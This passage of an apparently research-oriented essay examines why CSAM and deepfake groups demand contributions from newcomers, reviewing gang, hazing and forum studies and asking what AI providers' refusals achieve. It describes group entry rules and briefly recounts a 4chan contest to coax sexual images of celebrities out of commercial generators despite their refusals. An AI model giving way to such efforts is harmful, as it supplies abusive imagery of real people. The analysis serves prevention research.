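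| Explanation | What the group should demand | What it should accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| Screening out infiltrators | A crime that police can't get permission to commit | Other proof that police can't fake, such as a prison record |
| Mutual incrimination | Evidence that identifies the newcomer | Other blackmail material, even if nobody wants to look at it |
| Keeping out free riders | Regular contributions, with expulsion for people who stop | Money or useful work |
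| Supply | New material that members like | The same material from any source |

Dreamboard's rules fit several of these motives. The entry requirement is consistent with screening. The 50-day quota makes sense as a way to deter free riders, but makes little sense as a test for police, because an officer who had passed once could probably pass again. The extra rewards for unseen material suggest that the group also wanted to increase its supply. The Korean room whose members targeted female soldiers asked applicants for their own service records, which have no entertainment value but would be very useful for blackmail.

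The room that demanded 300 photos is harder to explain. A single illegal photo would exclude most police officers, so the other 299 must have had another purpose. Perhaps the operator wanted a bigger collection or wanted to put off people who were only curious. The number could also have been bravado that nobody enforced.

### What street gangs add

Sociologists have tested the screening explanation more directly on street gangs than on any online group. In *Street Gang Recruitment*, Densley (2012) used signalling theory to ask why only some young people from similar backgrounds get into gangs. According to a summary in *What Stringer Bell Can Teach Us about Gangs* (Hoekstra, 2012), his research in London found that gangs look for recruits already known for effective but "disciplined violence". A feared recruit adds to the gang's reputation, and a feared gang has to fight less. Some gangs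 turned on members known for indiscriminate violence because they had become a liability.

The most extreme candidate isn't necessarily the most attractive to a group. The gangs were looking for a particular quality, and uncontrolled violence was evidence that a person lacked it. Something similar may be true of the CSAM forums that promoted members partly for good behaviour.

Pyrooz and Densley then tested the theory in *Selection into Street Gangs* (2016), using the NLSY97, a US government survey that has followed about 9,000 people born in the early 1980s. They combined survey answers into a scale meant to capture signals that are hard to fake. People who scored higher were more likely to join a gang later. Their offending also rose more after they joined, though this relationship was not linear. Both results held when the researchers adjusted for other explanations.

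The abstract of *Selection into Street Gangs* calls the analysis "suggestive", which seems right. A survey of individuals can show who ended up in a gang, but not whether the gang chose them over other candidates. Tough teenagers might join gangs because their friends are there, without anyone reading signals. The scale also measured what the young people were already like, so the result doesn't show that gangs made them commit a crime to get in.

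There is also some doubt about how formal gang recruitment is. In *Going Solo*, a study of drug dealing in one London gang, Windle and Briggs (2015) found that seven practitioners tended to describe a hierarchy with formal recruitment, which differed from what the researchers found elsewhere in their research. Professionals may see more organisation than there is, perhaps because a structured gang is easier to explain and to police. The same caution applies to the claim that most 764 groups require footage from newcomers, which comes from the FBI.

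### Which explanations survive a pseudonym?

A London gang can ask around about a recruit, and somebody will know his name, his street and probably his brother. Campana describes local recruitment as a weak form of hostage-taking because the group knows where to find a defector's family. In an extreme case from the Sicilian mafia, eight relatives of the mafioso Tommaso Buscetta were murdered in the mafia war of the early 1980s, though none of them had any role in the organisation. More were killed after he became a state witness.

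An online group often knows a newcomer only by a username. *Trust and Relationship Development Among Users in Dark Web Child Sexual Exploitation* (Kloess and van der Bruggen, 2021) reviewed 21 studies of how trust develops in such networks and in other online crime. Cybercriminal forums compensate for the lack of information with background checks, referrals, transcripts of earlier conversations, evidence of past crimes and exchanges of compromising information. CSAM forums may ask newcomers for material for the same reason. However, much of the evidence comes from other settings, such as drug markets, hacking forums and the ordinary internet.

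A group that wants more content has the same reason to demand it from anonymous members, because a file is just as useful whoever sent it. Demanding a crime also screens out anonymous infiltrators almost as well, because they still have their own reasons not to commit it. A police officer using a false name, for example, is still bound by the law. Anonymity may even give groups more reason to screen, since they can't check a newcomer in any other way.

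A group can limit free riding with a quota, which only requires it to keep count for each username, but an expelled member can come back under a new one. Kloess and van der Bruggen point out that members also have a reason to change names occasionally, because a long history under one name helps the police as well as the member's reputation. An entry requirement partly solves this problem, because people who must submit another batch of images for every new username will take care not to lose the one they have.

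Anonymity weakens mutual incrimination the most. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a member would gain 50 by informing on the group and lose 400 if his own crime were exposed. If the group knows his name and its evidence has a 50% chance of leading to his arrest, his expected loss from informing is 200, so he keeps quiet. If the group has only a username and the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 20, and the threat no longer deters him. A group that wants this kind of hold has to find out who its members are, which may be why some groups demand identity cards, service records or a face on camera. Synthetic images give a group especially little hold over a member who uses a pseudonym. They may well be illegal, but unlike a recording of the newcomer committing a crime, they don't show who is responsible.

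### What each explanation means for an AI provider

A provider's refusals and rate limits raise p, which is how hard it is to get content. If a group mainly wants supply, this works against it. When the provider's service was the easiest way for newcomers to get content, they bring less or some of them give up. Such a group has no obvious way to gain from the refusals.

Refusals can help a group that wants to screen newcomers. In the earlier example, an unrestricted image generator cut the burden of obtaining content to 5, which let the curious outsider in. Refusals that raise the burden back to 60 keep that person out and restore the group's test. The group then has fewer time-wasters to deal with and may trust its newcomers more. If committed newcomers already have collections, refusals raise the burden only for the curious, which makes the test even better at telling the two apart.

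This is a real reason to doubt that every refusal hurts the group, but it seems weaker than it first appears. The people whom refusals exclude would otherwise have joined a criminal group, and it is good that they don't. Refusals would do more damage if they shut out police who could otherwise have got in. But the law already keeps most officers out, however easy the content is to make, and officers with a court's permission to use artificial images don't have to get past a commercial service's filters to make them.

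Refusals probably matter least to a group that wants incriminating evidence. If one kind of crime becomes hard to commit, the group can ask for another, such as a threatening message to a real person. A provider's report to the police might do more, because a threat to reveal someone's crime loses much of its force once the police know about it, particularly if the person can expect leniency. That could help a child who is acting under orders and believes there is no way back, but only if the child knows how the police would respond.

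Refusals affect groups that worry about free riders differently, because their members must meet a quota repeatedly. Members who have already met an entry requirement have no reason to leave when refusals come later. With a quota, suppose that 50 days of membership are worth 20 to someone and the effort of producing the images for that period is 5 in the same units. If refusals raise that effort to 25, leaving becomes the better choice, even for a long-standing member. The group could keep such members by accepting money or chores instead, as Kidflix did with its tokens.

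## Does initiation bind people to a group?

Members of groups that demand a contribution from every newcomer may be loyal because the demand kept less committed people out, not because contributing made them loyal. Woodhams, Kloess and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and Behaviors of Anonymous Users of Dark Web Platforms*, lean towards this explanation for forums that require new CSAM for entry and continued membership. They expect these members to be highly motivated to offend, given the effort it took to get in. But all four forums in their sample were invite-only, so they couldn't compare these members with people on open forums.

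The other possibility is that contributing makes half-hearted newcomers committed. If so, stopping a first contribution also prevents some of the later ones. If contributing only reveals commitment, someone who is stopped is as motivated as before and will probably try again.

### Two ways that contributing could change a person

Effort justification is the tendency to value something more because it was hard or unpleasant to get. The usual explanation comes from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people are uncomfortable when their beliefs clash and try to reduce the discomfort. Someone who suffers to join a group and then finds it dull has two beliefs that clash. The suffering can't be undone, so the easiest way to reduce the discomfort is to decide that the group is rather good. In the earlier model of a newcomer's choice, this would raise V, the value of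 membership, after the person joined.

The foot-in-the-door effect is the tendency of people who have agreed to a small request to agree to a larger one later. One common explanation is that people judge what kind of person they are partly by their past actions. A newcomer who has shared one illegal image may then see sharing another as a smaller step. This would lower a, the newcomer's personal reluctance, without changing the value of membership.

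A group that relied on effort justification would make entry hard, while a group that relied on the foot-in-the-door effect would start with something easy and ask for more later. Soranet's promotion rule, which rewarded more severe images, looks more like the second approach. Mutual incrimination differs from both because it can keep a person in a group he has come to hate.

### The initiation experiments

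*The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (Aronson and Mills, 1959) is the classic test of effort justification. The researchers recruited 63 college women for discussions about the psychology of sex and randomly assigned 21 to each of three conditions. In the severe condition, a woman had to read obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter before she could join. In the mild condition, she read five words related to sex but not obscene, and in the control condition she read nothing.

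Each woman then listened through headphones to what she believed was her new group talking. It was a recording that Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could. The speakers mumbled, contradicted themselves and left sentences unfinished. Afterwards the women rated the discussion and the people in it on 17 scales.

Total ratings averaged 195.3 in the severe condition, 171.1 in the mild condition and 166.7 in the control condition. The difference between severe and mild, about 1.4 points per scale, was statistically significant, but the small difference between mild and control was not. The embarrassing initiation therefore made a boring group seem better, while the token one had no measurable effect.

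Random assignment is this experiment's great strength. On average, the women in the three conditions should have been equally keen to join, and only one refused the test and dropped out, so self-selection can't easily explain the result. But the group didn't exist, and the women rated one recorded conversation minutes after the initiation. Aronson and Mills didn't measure whether anyone would have come back a month later or done anything for the group.

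Gerard and Mathewson (1966), in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group*, modified the experiment to rule out several other explanations of the effect, and their results supported dissonance theory. But in a 1962 experiment by Schopler and Bateson, the participants in the severe condition who felt most embarrassed liked the group less than those who felt less embarrassed, which is the opposite of what dissonance theory predicts.

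Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do*, repeated the original experiment with 70 people and gave about half of them a reward for completing the initiation. The effect of severity depended on whether people got the reward. According to dissonance theory, a reward gives people another reason for having gone through the initiation, so they have less need to persuade themselves that the group is good. Abuse groups nearly always reward contributions, at least with access to material, so they are a poor match for the original experiment.

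Choice matters for the same reason. Aronson and Mills told each woman that she was free to refuse the test, though she couldn't join without it. A child who is blackmailed into producing footage already knows why they did it and doesn't need another explanation. Effort justification therefore gives little reason to expect coerced children to grow fond of the group.

A person who has shared abuse material could resolve the discomfort by deciding that the group is worth it, but could also decide that the material does no harm. Woodhams and colleagues describe earlier research on an online support forum where self-identified paedophiles justified themselves mainly by denying that children were harmed. If contributing pushes people towards that belief, it could make further offending easier without making them more loyal to the group. The initiation experiments can't test this, because only the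 newcomer suffered in them.

### Initiations in real groups

*Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations* (Lodewijkx and Syroit, 2001) tested effort justification on Dutch students joining real organisations. One organisation admitted only women and put them through about a week of hard labour, little sleep and little food at a campsite, followed by evening meetings where senior members might humiliate them. The other admitted men and women, let newcomers keep their own names and clothes, and held no such meetings. Newcomers filled in questionnaires at the camp and again one to two weeks after the initiation ended.

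The study included 202 newcomers from the severe organisation and 46 from the mild one. Lodewijkx and Syroit drew two random samples of 46 from the 202 to compare groups of equal size and check whether the result held in both samples. The ratings below run from 1 to 5. Liking comes from the second questionnaire, and the other rows average both questionnaires.

| Rating | Severe, sample 1 | Severe, sample 2 | Mild |
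|---|---|---|---|
| How unpleasant the experience was | 4.03 | 4.28 | 3.56 |
| Low mood | 3.14 | 3.03 | 2.34 |
| Friendly contact with other newcomers | 4.06 | 4.23 | 3.83 |
| Liking for the group at the end | 3.96 | 4.16 | 4.12 |

The severe initiation was clearly more unpleasant, but it didn't make newcomers like the group more. Newcomers in a low mood at the camp tended to like the group less, with a correlation of −0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Those who had more friendly contact with other newcomers liked the group somewhat more, however harsh they found the initiation. Lodewijkx and Syroit suggest that going through something together, harsh or not, gives newcomers a reason to talk to one another, and that talking makes them like the group more.

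The two organisations also differed in size, politics and the sex of their members, and any of these differences could have hidden a real effect of severity. But eighteen women withdrew or left the camp early, and they were probably among the least enthusiastic. Losing them should have raised average liking in the severe organisation and so biased the comparison in favour of effort justification, yet average liking there was no higher than in the mild one.

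Research on hazing (putting newcomers through ordeals with no obvious connection to what the group does) gives a similar picture. For *Does hazing actually increase group solidarity* (2022), Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas followed six sets of newcomers to an American fraternity through its roughly ten-week induction. The newcomers completed five anonymous surveys about how harsh and enjoyable the induction was and their solidarity with one another and the chapter. According to Kent State University's *Groundbreaking Study of Fraternity Hazing Co-Authored by Kent State Researcher*, the surveys measured solidarity in seven ways so that nobody could object that the study had missed the right kind.

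Solidarity grew over the ten weeks, but the harshness of the hazing explained little of the growth. Cimino told The Daily Texan, in *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022), that severity had slight positive links to solidarity, but that these were "dwarfed" by the effect of how much fun the newcomers were having. The study covered only one fraternity and did not assign members to harsh or gentle treatment. Even so, it is better evidence about months of membership than an experiment that ended within the hour.

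Some evidence does suggest that initiation bonds people to a group. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* includes a survey of 146 past and current members of American fraternities and sororities. Those who regarded their initiation as a defining experience felt more strongly that they were one with the group (a correlation of 0.43). But the question was about how much the initiation meant to them, not how severe it was, and devotion to the group may lead members to look back on their initiation as more important.

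Cimino suggested to Kent State University that hazing may work by making less committed people leave. This would be self-selection again, and would explain why harsher hazing goes with so little extra solidarity. In *Are Hazing Rituals Fungible*, Cimino and Thomas (2026) sort a century of theories into three families, according to whether hazing creates solidarity, establishes dominance over newcomers or selects committed members. They conclude that rigorous, direct evidence for any of the three, including selection, is minimal.

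Researchers have tested the foot-in-the-door effect even less in groups like these. The closest work, *Deconflating Buffoonery and Hazing* (Roosevelt, 2018), tested the common assumption that low-grade hazing is a gateway to severe hazing, and the data didn't support it. However, that assumption is about how hazing escalates, which isn't quite the same as whether a person who has agreed to one request will agree to a bigger one.

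### What keeps people posting on an abuse forum?

Hazing is an imperfect comparison because a fraternity gains nothing obvious from a newcomer's exhaustion, while an abuse group gets material it wants. Blokland, Daser and colleagues (2024) studied such a group directly in *Why do users continue to contribute to darknet Child Sexual Abuse Material*, using the complete records of a CSAM forum that ran from February 2015 until police closed it that July. Of its 1,146 registered members, 462 (40.3%) posted on its public pages.

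Those 462 people wrote 6,772 messages. About three-quarters were replies, and the other 1,613 were original posts, which started new conversations. Of the original posts, 906 contained a link. Blokland and colleagues couldn't follow the links years later, but they read a random sample of 500 posts with links and found that 95.6% referred directly to CSAM. They therefore treated a link as a sign that a member was sharing CSAM.

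A few members did most of the posting. Blokland and colleagues sorted members by weekly activity and found three typical patterns, one of which was frequent posting for as long as the forum lasted. The small group with this pattern increasingly dominated the public conversation after the first ten weeks. Replies were also concentrated on a few people, far more so than in any of 10,000 random networks of the same size.

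Blokland and colleagues then examined which factors were associated with a shorter wait before a member's next original post. They used survival analysis, a set of methods for studying the time until an event. Its central quantity is the hazard, the rate at which the event occurs at a given moment among people who have not yet experienced it. A hazard ratio divides one such rate by another, so 1.10 means a 10% higher rate and 0.90 means a 10% lower one.

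Each extra day since a member had registered was associated with a 2% higher rate of posting again (hazard ratio 1.020). This compounds to a rate about 81% higher for thirty extra days (1.020^30 ≈ 1.81). These figures apply to members whose latest post got no replies, because in the model, the effect of time varies with the number of replies. For a post with ten replies, the published ratios imply that an extra day makes almost no difference.

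Each reply to a member's latest post was associated with a 2.2% lower rate of posting again (hazard ratio 0.978). Ten replies would correspond to a rate about 20% lower. In an analysis of only posts with links, the rate was 7.2% lower per reply.

The result for replies surprised Blokland and colleagues, who had expected attention to encourage members to post again, as positive feedback does on lawful forums. Hostile replies don't explain the result, because in a sample of 500, 380 were encouraging and only two were negative. Blokland and colleagues speculate that the most admired material gets the most replies and is also the hardest to obtain, so the people who share it need longer to find more. Another possible explanation is that the model measured the time until the next original post, so a member who spent a week answering people in his own thread would look inactive.

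Neither result shows what causes people to post, because replies and length of membership were not randomly assigned. The model accounts for some members always posting more than others, but not for changes in a person's life, such as acquiring a new collection. The dates are also unreliable. The registration date was missing for 47.4% of the members who posted, so the researchers used the date of their first post instead, which leaves out any time those people spent reading before they posted.

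The figure for previous posts is the most relevant to the foot-in-the-door effect. If every contribution made the next one easier, members with more previous posts should post again sooner. In one version of the model they did, with a hazard ratio of 1.016 per previous post. Once the researchers added time since registration, the ratio fell to 0.991, so more previous posts were now associated with slightly slower posting. Because the result changes direction, it gives the foot-in-the-door effect very little support.

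The result for first posts fits self-selection a little better. Members who wrote a longer first post tended to post again sooner, which Blokland and colleagues read as a sign that these members already wanted to belong. But the pattern wasn't statistically significant for posts with links alone, which matter most here.

All of these models cover only the 360 members who made at least one original post, so they cannot show how making a first post affected a person. Many of these members made few original posts after their first. The median member made two in total, while the most active made 80.

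### A lawful group that required participation

An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly deciding which groups have a contribution requirement. This would be unethical with an abuse group, but *Commit* (Popowski, Zhang and Bernstein, 2024) did it with ordinary group chats. It put 57 people into 12 groups of four or five, mostly strangers, for three weeks. In half the groups, members couldn't see the conversation in any two-day period until they promised to post at least once during it. The other groups had no such rule but got just as many reminders to take part.

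Members who faced the requirement sent a median of 17.5 messages, against 8 in the other groups. By the end, 87% of them had never gone a full week without posting, compared with 19% of the others. The requirement was assigned at random, so the difference probably reflects its effect on people's behavior rather than keener people choosing the stricter groups.

In interviews, participants said that the promise gave them an excuse to start a conversation, and that they felt more confident of an answer because everybody else had promised too. Some also felt guilty when they didn't post, though the app never punished anyone for breaking a promise. Effort justification probably doesn't explain the effect, because promising took little effort: people just tapped a button.

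With only six groups on each side, one or two unusually active groups could have changed the results substantially. The participants were also mostly students who received a gift card or course credit, and Popowski and colleagues think those who disliked the rule would probably have quit in ordinary life. An abuse group's requirement would drive away far more people than this one did. The experiment still shows that a recurring requirement can keep people active without any suffering at the start. If that carries over to abuse groups at all, it applies more to a quota like Dreamboard's than to a one-time entry requirement.

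### Is the first contribution the one to stop?

The forum that Blokland and colleagues studied gives a rough idea of how much depends on the answer. Suppose that something had blocked the first original post of each of the 360 members who made one. The forum would have lost only 22% of its 1,613 original posts if every member had carried on unchanged with what would have been their second post, but all of them if every member had given up for good. The actual loss would fall somewhere in between, and none of this research shows where.

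The psychological case for concentrating on the first contribution is weak. In some laboratory experiments, people valued a group more when joining it took more effort, an effect called effort justification. But in real organisations, harsher initiations have been associated with little or no extra attachment. The evidence is even weaker for a foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. It would be unwise to assume that one upload turns a curious person into a committed member, or that preventing it ends the commitment of someone already attached to the group.

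A better reason to focus on the first contribution is that some groups won't let anyone in without it. This reason holds whether or not contributing changes people's feelings. A newcomer who never gets into such a group can't open its material, earn its ranks or spend months among people who treat abuse as normal. On the forum Blokland and colleagues studied, time since registration was the factor most clearly linked to further posting. That link may not be causal, but a person who stays outside accumulates no time as a member. The group's operator also gets no evidence to use against that person.

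The argument mostly doesn't apply to an open forum, where newcomers can read and download whether or not they post. The better target there is probably the small number of members who post constantly, and the aim would be to stop the person, because blocking one of 80 posts achieves little. In a group with a quota, blocking a later contribution could remove someone as effectively as blocking the first.

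An obstacle that delays newcomers without stopping them makes joining harder, and because of effort justification, those who get through might value the group more. This effect is probably small, since harshness mattered little in the Dutch organisations and the American fraternity. It is still a reason to prefer measures that keep people out over measures that only make them work harder.

For groups that require a contribution to enter, stopping the first one probably matters more than stopping a typical later one. The effect on access is fairly safe to assume if the group enforces its rule and the newcomer can't easily get the content elsewhere. How much a first contribution changes the person who makes it is still close to a guess, because no study has compared people who were stopped just before contributing with similar people who went ahead.

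## Is generative AI used to meet these demands, and do the groups accept the result?

An AI provider can block a newcomer's first contribution only if the newcomer asks its service to make it, and how often that happens is hard to establish. There is plenty of evidence that AI-generated content circulates in abuse groups, and fairly good evidence that some members make it to gain standing. There is very little evidence that anyone has used AI to supply content a group demanded, which is the claim that matters most for refusals.

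### AI content in the groups

In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The increase is steep partly because the 2024 figure was so low. AI-generated material is still a small share of what the foundation handles, but its analysts probably miss some because they label material AI-generated only when the source or the file's metadata indicates it.

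Much of this material appears on the same forums as recorded abuse. *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection* (2025), which draws on a database of stored pages from darkweb forums, reports that some forums had subsections specifically for AI-generated content. Forum members also share custom models for making it. On one forum that the Internet Watch Foundation examined in December 2025, 202 such models were available, some of which reproduced the faces of known victims.

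None of this shows that anyone had to contribute. An open forum could have a busy AI section simply because its members like the material.

### Making it for standing

Some people who make AI content are admired for it. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that members of one dark web forum had thanked a single maker of AI images and videos more than 3,000 times. Its analysts say that makers on such forums share their work with a "fanbase" rather than selling it openly, and that they are rewarded with praise and a reputation as top creators. In 2024, the foundation described another offender who had shared models of 128 victims and seems to be still active.

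This is good evidence about status, because analysts can count the thanks on the forum. It is weaker evidence about rank, because thanks don't show that a member was let into a locked section. On some of the forums that police seized between 2009 and 2014, new material could earn a member promotion, so a member who makes a lot of AI material might well rise under similar rules today.

Makers on the image board 4chan get less lasting credit, because few people there use a name. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) covers 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025 in threads devoted to sexual fakes of real people. Users with a username wrote only about 4% of them. The researchers read a sample of posts to identify what people were doing, then trained a classifier to label the rest. Some people made images on request, some taught newcomers or passed on tools,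 and others made requests or just talked. The researchers linked the teachers to 56.3% of cases in which someone became an active maker, though anonymity makes it hard to follow most posters over time.

These threads are public, and newcomers can ask regulars for a picture without giving anything in return, which is nearly the reverse of a contribution requirement.

An earlier 4chan community produced the sexual fakes of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports that Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, traced them to a thread where users treated making such images as a game. Users tried to get sexual images of famous women from commercial image generators that were supposed to refuse. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) describes weeks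 of daily competitions. The pictures moved from 4chan to Telegram and then to X, where one drew more than 45 million views in 17 hours, according to BNN Bloomberg. OpenAI said that the Swift images didn't come from ChatGPT or its developer interface. Microsoft was still investigating, but said it had strengthened its safety systems.

The game is unusually clear evidence that people used commercial AI services to perform for a group. However, it had no entry rule, and Graphika concluded that the challenge itself motivated the players. The refusals presumably helped to make the pictures worth posting, because a picture from a model without filters would have posed no challenge and impressed the other players less.

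Status seems to matter in the Korean rooms too. Chang Dahye, a researcher at the Korean Institute of Criminology and Justice, said that men who mock women with these images "get affirmation from each other" (Gong, 2024, *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes*). Truthdig's *Inside South Korea's Thriving Digital Sex Abuse Machine* describes a site for intimate footage filmed without consent, which had 100,000 daily users in 2025. Its users have started to misuse commercial AI tools, including one of Google's, to make nude images of women in the style of collectable figurines. The article also mentions separate rooms for high-ranking members but doesn't connect the AI images with rank.

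### The Korean bots and their credits

The largest Korean room, with more than 220,000 participants, worked more like a shop than a club. A user uploaded a photo of a woman, and a bot returned a fake sexual image of her within 5 to 7 seconds. After a few free pictures, users paid in "diamonds", which they could buy with cryptocurrency or earn by inviting other people, according to Cha and colleagues.

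The diamonds therefore rewarded users for bringing in customers, which is ordinary marketing for a criminal product. Users did not have to contribute abusive content to gain access. The Korea Daily's *Generative AI drives surge in deepfake porn in South Korea* reports that some bots offered "cash" for inviting new users, while others required users to subscribe to similar channels. A compulsory subscription is a condition of access, but it only gives the operators a bigger audience. Medeiros and colleagues found a similar trade on Reddit, where posts linked to 54 commercial "nudify" apps, and they count app credits among the resources that sustain these communities.

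Someone could still use a bot like this to meet another group's demand. At the price The Korea Daily reported, 49 cents a picture, a hypothetical order of 300 pictures would cost $147, which suggests that such a demand is cheap to meet if the group accepts synthetic images. The person running the bot decides what it will make, so a stricter policy at a large AI company changes nothing unless the bot secretly relies on that company's model.

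### Has any group required AI content?

In several of the Korean rooms, newcomers contributed raw material for the AI rather than its output. A screenshot reproduced by Cha and colleagues shows that members of a military chat room called their requests for victims' photos "tribute forms". Army Technology describes a channel with 850 members in which some supplied servicewomen's photos and details and others made the fakes. According to Asia Economy's *Over 200 Middle and High Schools... Deepfake 'Gyeopjijinbang' Shock Spreads*, members of rooms for particular schools and universities similarly posted a woman's personal details, checked whether anyone else in the room knew her, and commissioned deepfakes.

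A Truthdig reporter who entered some Telegram rooms undercover, with activists posing as men, found the same kind of demand. The administrator wanted each applicant to send a picture of a woman he knew, along with her age, her job and where she lived. Applicants also had to make up a degrading sexual story about her. A chatbot could write the story, so this is one of the few known entry demands where a text model's refusal might matter. It probably wouldn't matter much, because most applicants could write a few crude sentences themselves.

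Lee reported in 2021, in *Overseas-Made 'Deepfake' Spreading Online... More Sophisticated 'Ji-in Neungyok' Scams*, that rooms for humiliating acquaintances required an interview. The strict rules of 2024 therefore can't all have been a reaction to the publicity around the scandal that August.

At least one group seems to have demanded AI content. The clearest case is the room that asked for 300 illegal photos, which also required applicants to have a collection of deepfakes, and deepfakes are made with AI by definition. The screenshot shows the rule but not whether anyone met it. Applicants could have made the deepfakes, bought them or downloaded other people's, and an AI tool could have refused only those who tried to make their own.

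| Case | Does AI content circulate? | Do members make it for standing? | Did the group require it, and did AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkweb forums with AI sections | Yes | Some do, for thanks and reputation | Not shown |
| 4chan game, January 2024 | Yes | Yes, as a contest among mostly anonymous users | No entry rule |
| Telegram bot room | Yes | Users were mainly customers | No, access depended on payment or invitations |
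| Korean military and school rooms | Yes | Probably | They wanted photos and details to feed into AI |
| 300-photo room | Yes | Unclear | Required on paper, but no applicant is known |

Groups such as 764 are less likely to receive AI-generated contributions, because the footage of coerced victims that they reportedly demand is supposed to prove power over a real person. AI could still be used in the coercion. The Internet Watch Foundation has received reports from girls whose photos extortionists had altered to make them look naked. An offender who threatens a child with such a fake can end up with a real recording, and the group that receives it would have no reason to suspect that AI was involved.

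### Why providers rarely learn the motive

In September 2025 OpenAI described the patterns of child sexual exploitation it had seen on its services. Some users asked directly for CSAM. Others uploaded abuse material and asked ChatGPT to describe it in detail, used such uploads in sexual role-play, or asked for stories that sexualised children. OpenAI didn't mention groups, ranks or membership.

Most of these patterns look like private use, particularly the role-play, which involves only one user and a model. But a user could also post a story or description on a forum, and the request for it would look the same either way.

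In January 2026 an offender posted 16 images on a darkweb forum and claimed to have made them with Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation judged that three of the images were criminal under UK law, in the least severe category, but couldn't verify which tool had made them. If the claim was true, a commercial tool produced images that were shared on an abuse forum, though the offender apparently contributed them voluntarily.

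A provider looking only at requests has little chance of spotting such cases. Users have no reason to mention a group, and those who explain their requests may be lying. Indirect clues don't help much either, because people trying to satisfy a group are probably a small minority of those who make forbidden requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives 100,000 forbidden requests, 100 of them from newcomers trying to satisfy a group. Half of the newcomers' requests are for large batches of pictures, compared with 5% of the others. If the provider flags every large batch, it will flag 50 requests from newcomers and 4,995 from other people. Only about 1% of the flagged requests would come from newcomers, even though newcomers were ten times as likely to ask for a large batch.

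Police who seize a forum have the opposite problem, because they get the pictures without the requests. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compares how investigators would trace sexual images made with and without AI. A secretly filmed video may show the room, the offender's tattoos or another detail that points to one person, whereas a fake made from a public photo could have come from anyone with an internet connection. The AI service may hold the offender's queries, pictures and payment records, but investigators usually need a suspect to obtain them.

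Police who seize a suspect's phone or computer may find the original photo, the AI software and the finished fake on it. If the device also holds the conversation with the group, they could show that someone used AI to meet a demand. Such proof is therefore more likely to come from seized devices than from a provider's logs.

### Do the groups want synthetic content?

Many offenders are enthusiastic about AI material, and at least one group seems to have formed around it. In February 2025, police from 19 countries acted against an international group whose members distributed CSAM made entirely with AI. The police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 people, according to Europol figures cited by the Internet Watch Foundation.

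On forums that also carry recordings, a separate AI section lets members find synthetic content or avoid it. Praise in those sections is therefore a poor guide to what all members think, since collectors who care only about recordings have little reason to go there and comment.

Some forums expel members who try to make CSAM with cloud services such as Grok, because the company running the service might be able to identify them. This rule is a security measure, and members may still approve of AI-generated images. It also gives them a reason to avoid commercial services even if those services never refuse.

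A forum that wanted to ban all synthetic images would have trouble enforcing the rule. The foundation's analysts no longer find irregularities in the images, apart from slight blurring that an untrained viewer would miss, though videos with several people still contain errors more often. Some of the 2025 material seems deliberately imperfect, to look like amateur photography. One offender wrote that AI images "can be spotted in most cases" for now, but expected this to change.

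The line is even harder to draw when real recordings are altered with AI. Offenders use AI to sharpen old recordings, or to change faces and other identifying details. On a board like Dreamboard, which rewarded images that nobody there had seen, moderators would have had to decide whether an altered recording counted as new. If it did, members could keep meeting a quota after their unaltered recordings ran out.

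People who make AI content may not keep their high standing. The foundation reports that skilled makers are still in demand, but that single applications now do work that used to take several tools and some expertise. If anyone can make a convincing video, doing so will no longer be impressive, and groups that use content to rank or test people would have to ask for something fewer people can provide.

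Some groups already ask for things that an image generator can't easily supply, though probably not to keep out generated images. In the Korean school rooms, members looked for someone else who knew the woman in the photo, a check that even a realistic invented woman would fail. People in the military room wanted a real soldier's reaction to a message. Recorded footage of a coerced victim has become easier to fake, but a live stream is harder to fake because viewers can ask for something unexpected.

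It would be worrying if groups moved towards demanding live proof, because a newcomer would need a victim to provide it. Demands for synthetic images can also do serious harm, but a newcomer can meet them without contacting a victim. It is unclear whether the ease of making AI content has pushed any group towards live proof.

### Germany's artificial images for undercover police

German police were offering artificial images to such groups before good image generators were widely available. Investigators there use the term *Keuschheitsprobe*, or chastity test, for the requirement that a newcomer supply CSAM to show that he isn't a police officer. The detectives' union BDK wanted the police to use artificial images to pass this test.

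A law of March 2020 allows this under several conditions, set out in the text that the Bundestag legal affairs committee recommended. The images must not show anything that really happened, and police may not use a picture of a real child or adolescent to make them. Officers can use them only in a criminal investigation that would otherwise be hopeless or much more difficult. A court must consent in writing and for a limited time, and the application must include an account of how thoroughly the officers involved have prepared. In an emergency a prosecutor can consent instead, but the police must stop if the court hasn't agreed within three working days.

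The police began using the power quickly. In *Künstliche Kinderpornographie und Einsatz von Kinderpornographie als Druckmittel* (2020), state parliament members Löw and Graupner asked the Bavarian government about it. The government answered in September 2020 that Bavarian police had used artificial images since the law took effect. It kept no statistics, so it couldn't say how many investigations had succeeded or how many suspects the police had found this way. Löw and Graupner also stated that North Rhine-Westphalia had recently started using such images.

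The answer confirms that police offered synthetic content to abuse groups, but not that the groups accepted it. Lawmakers evidently expected the groups to accept it, or at least not to notice that it was synthetic. According to the Bundestag report, however, the Left party supported the power but said it remained to be seen whether police could make such material in practice, and whether offenders had now been warned.

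Technology has since resolved the first of these doubts. The second looks more serious because the law is public, so any operator can learn that a German officer may be able to supply an image. An operator who knows this should trust the test less.

### Could synthetic content replace recorded abuse?

According to the substitution argument, if a group accepts synthetic images of fictitious children, its members might have less reason to record the abuse of real ones. The argument is most appealing for groups that reward new material. A related suggestion is that synthetic content could give people with a sexual interest in children a safe outlet, but the Internet Watch Foundation says there is no evidence that it does.

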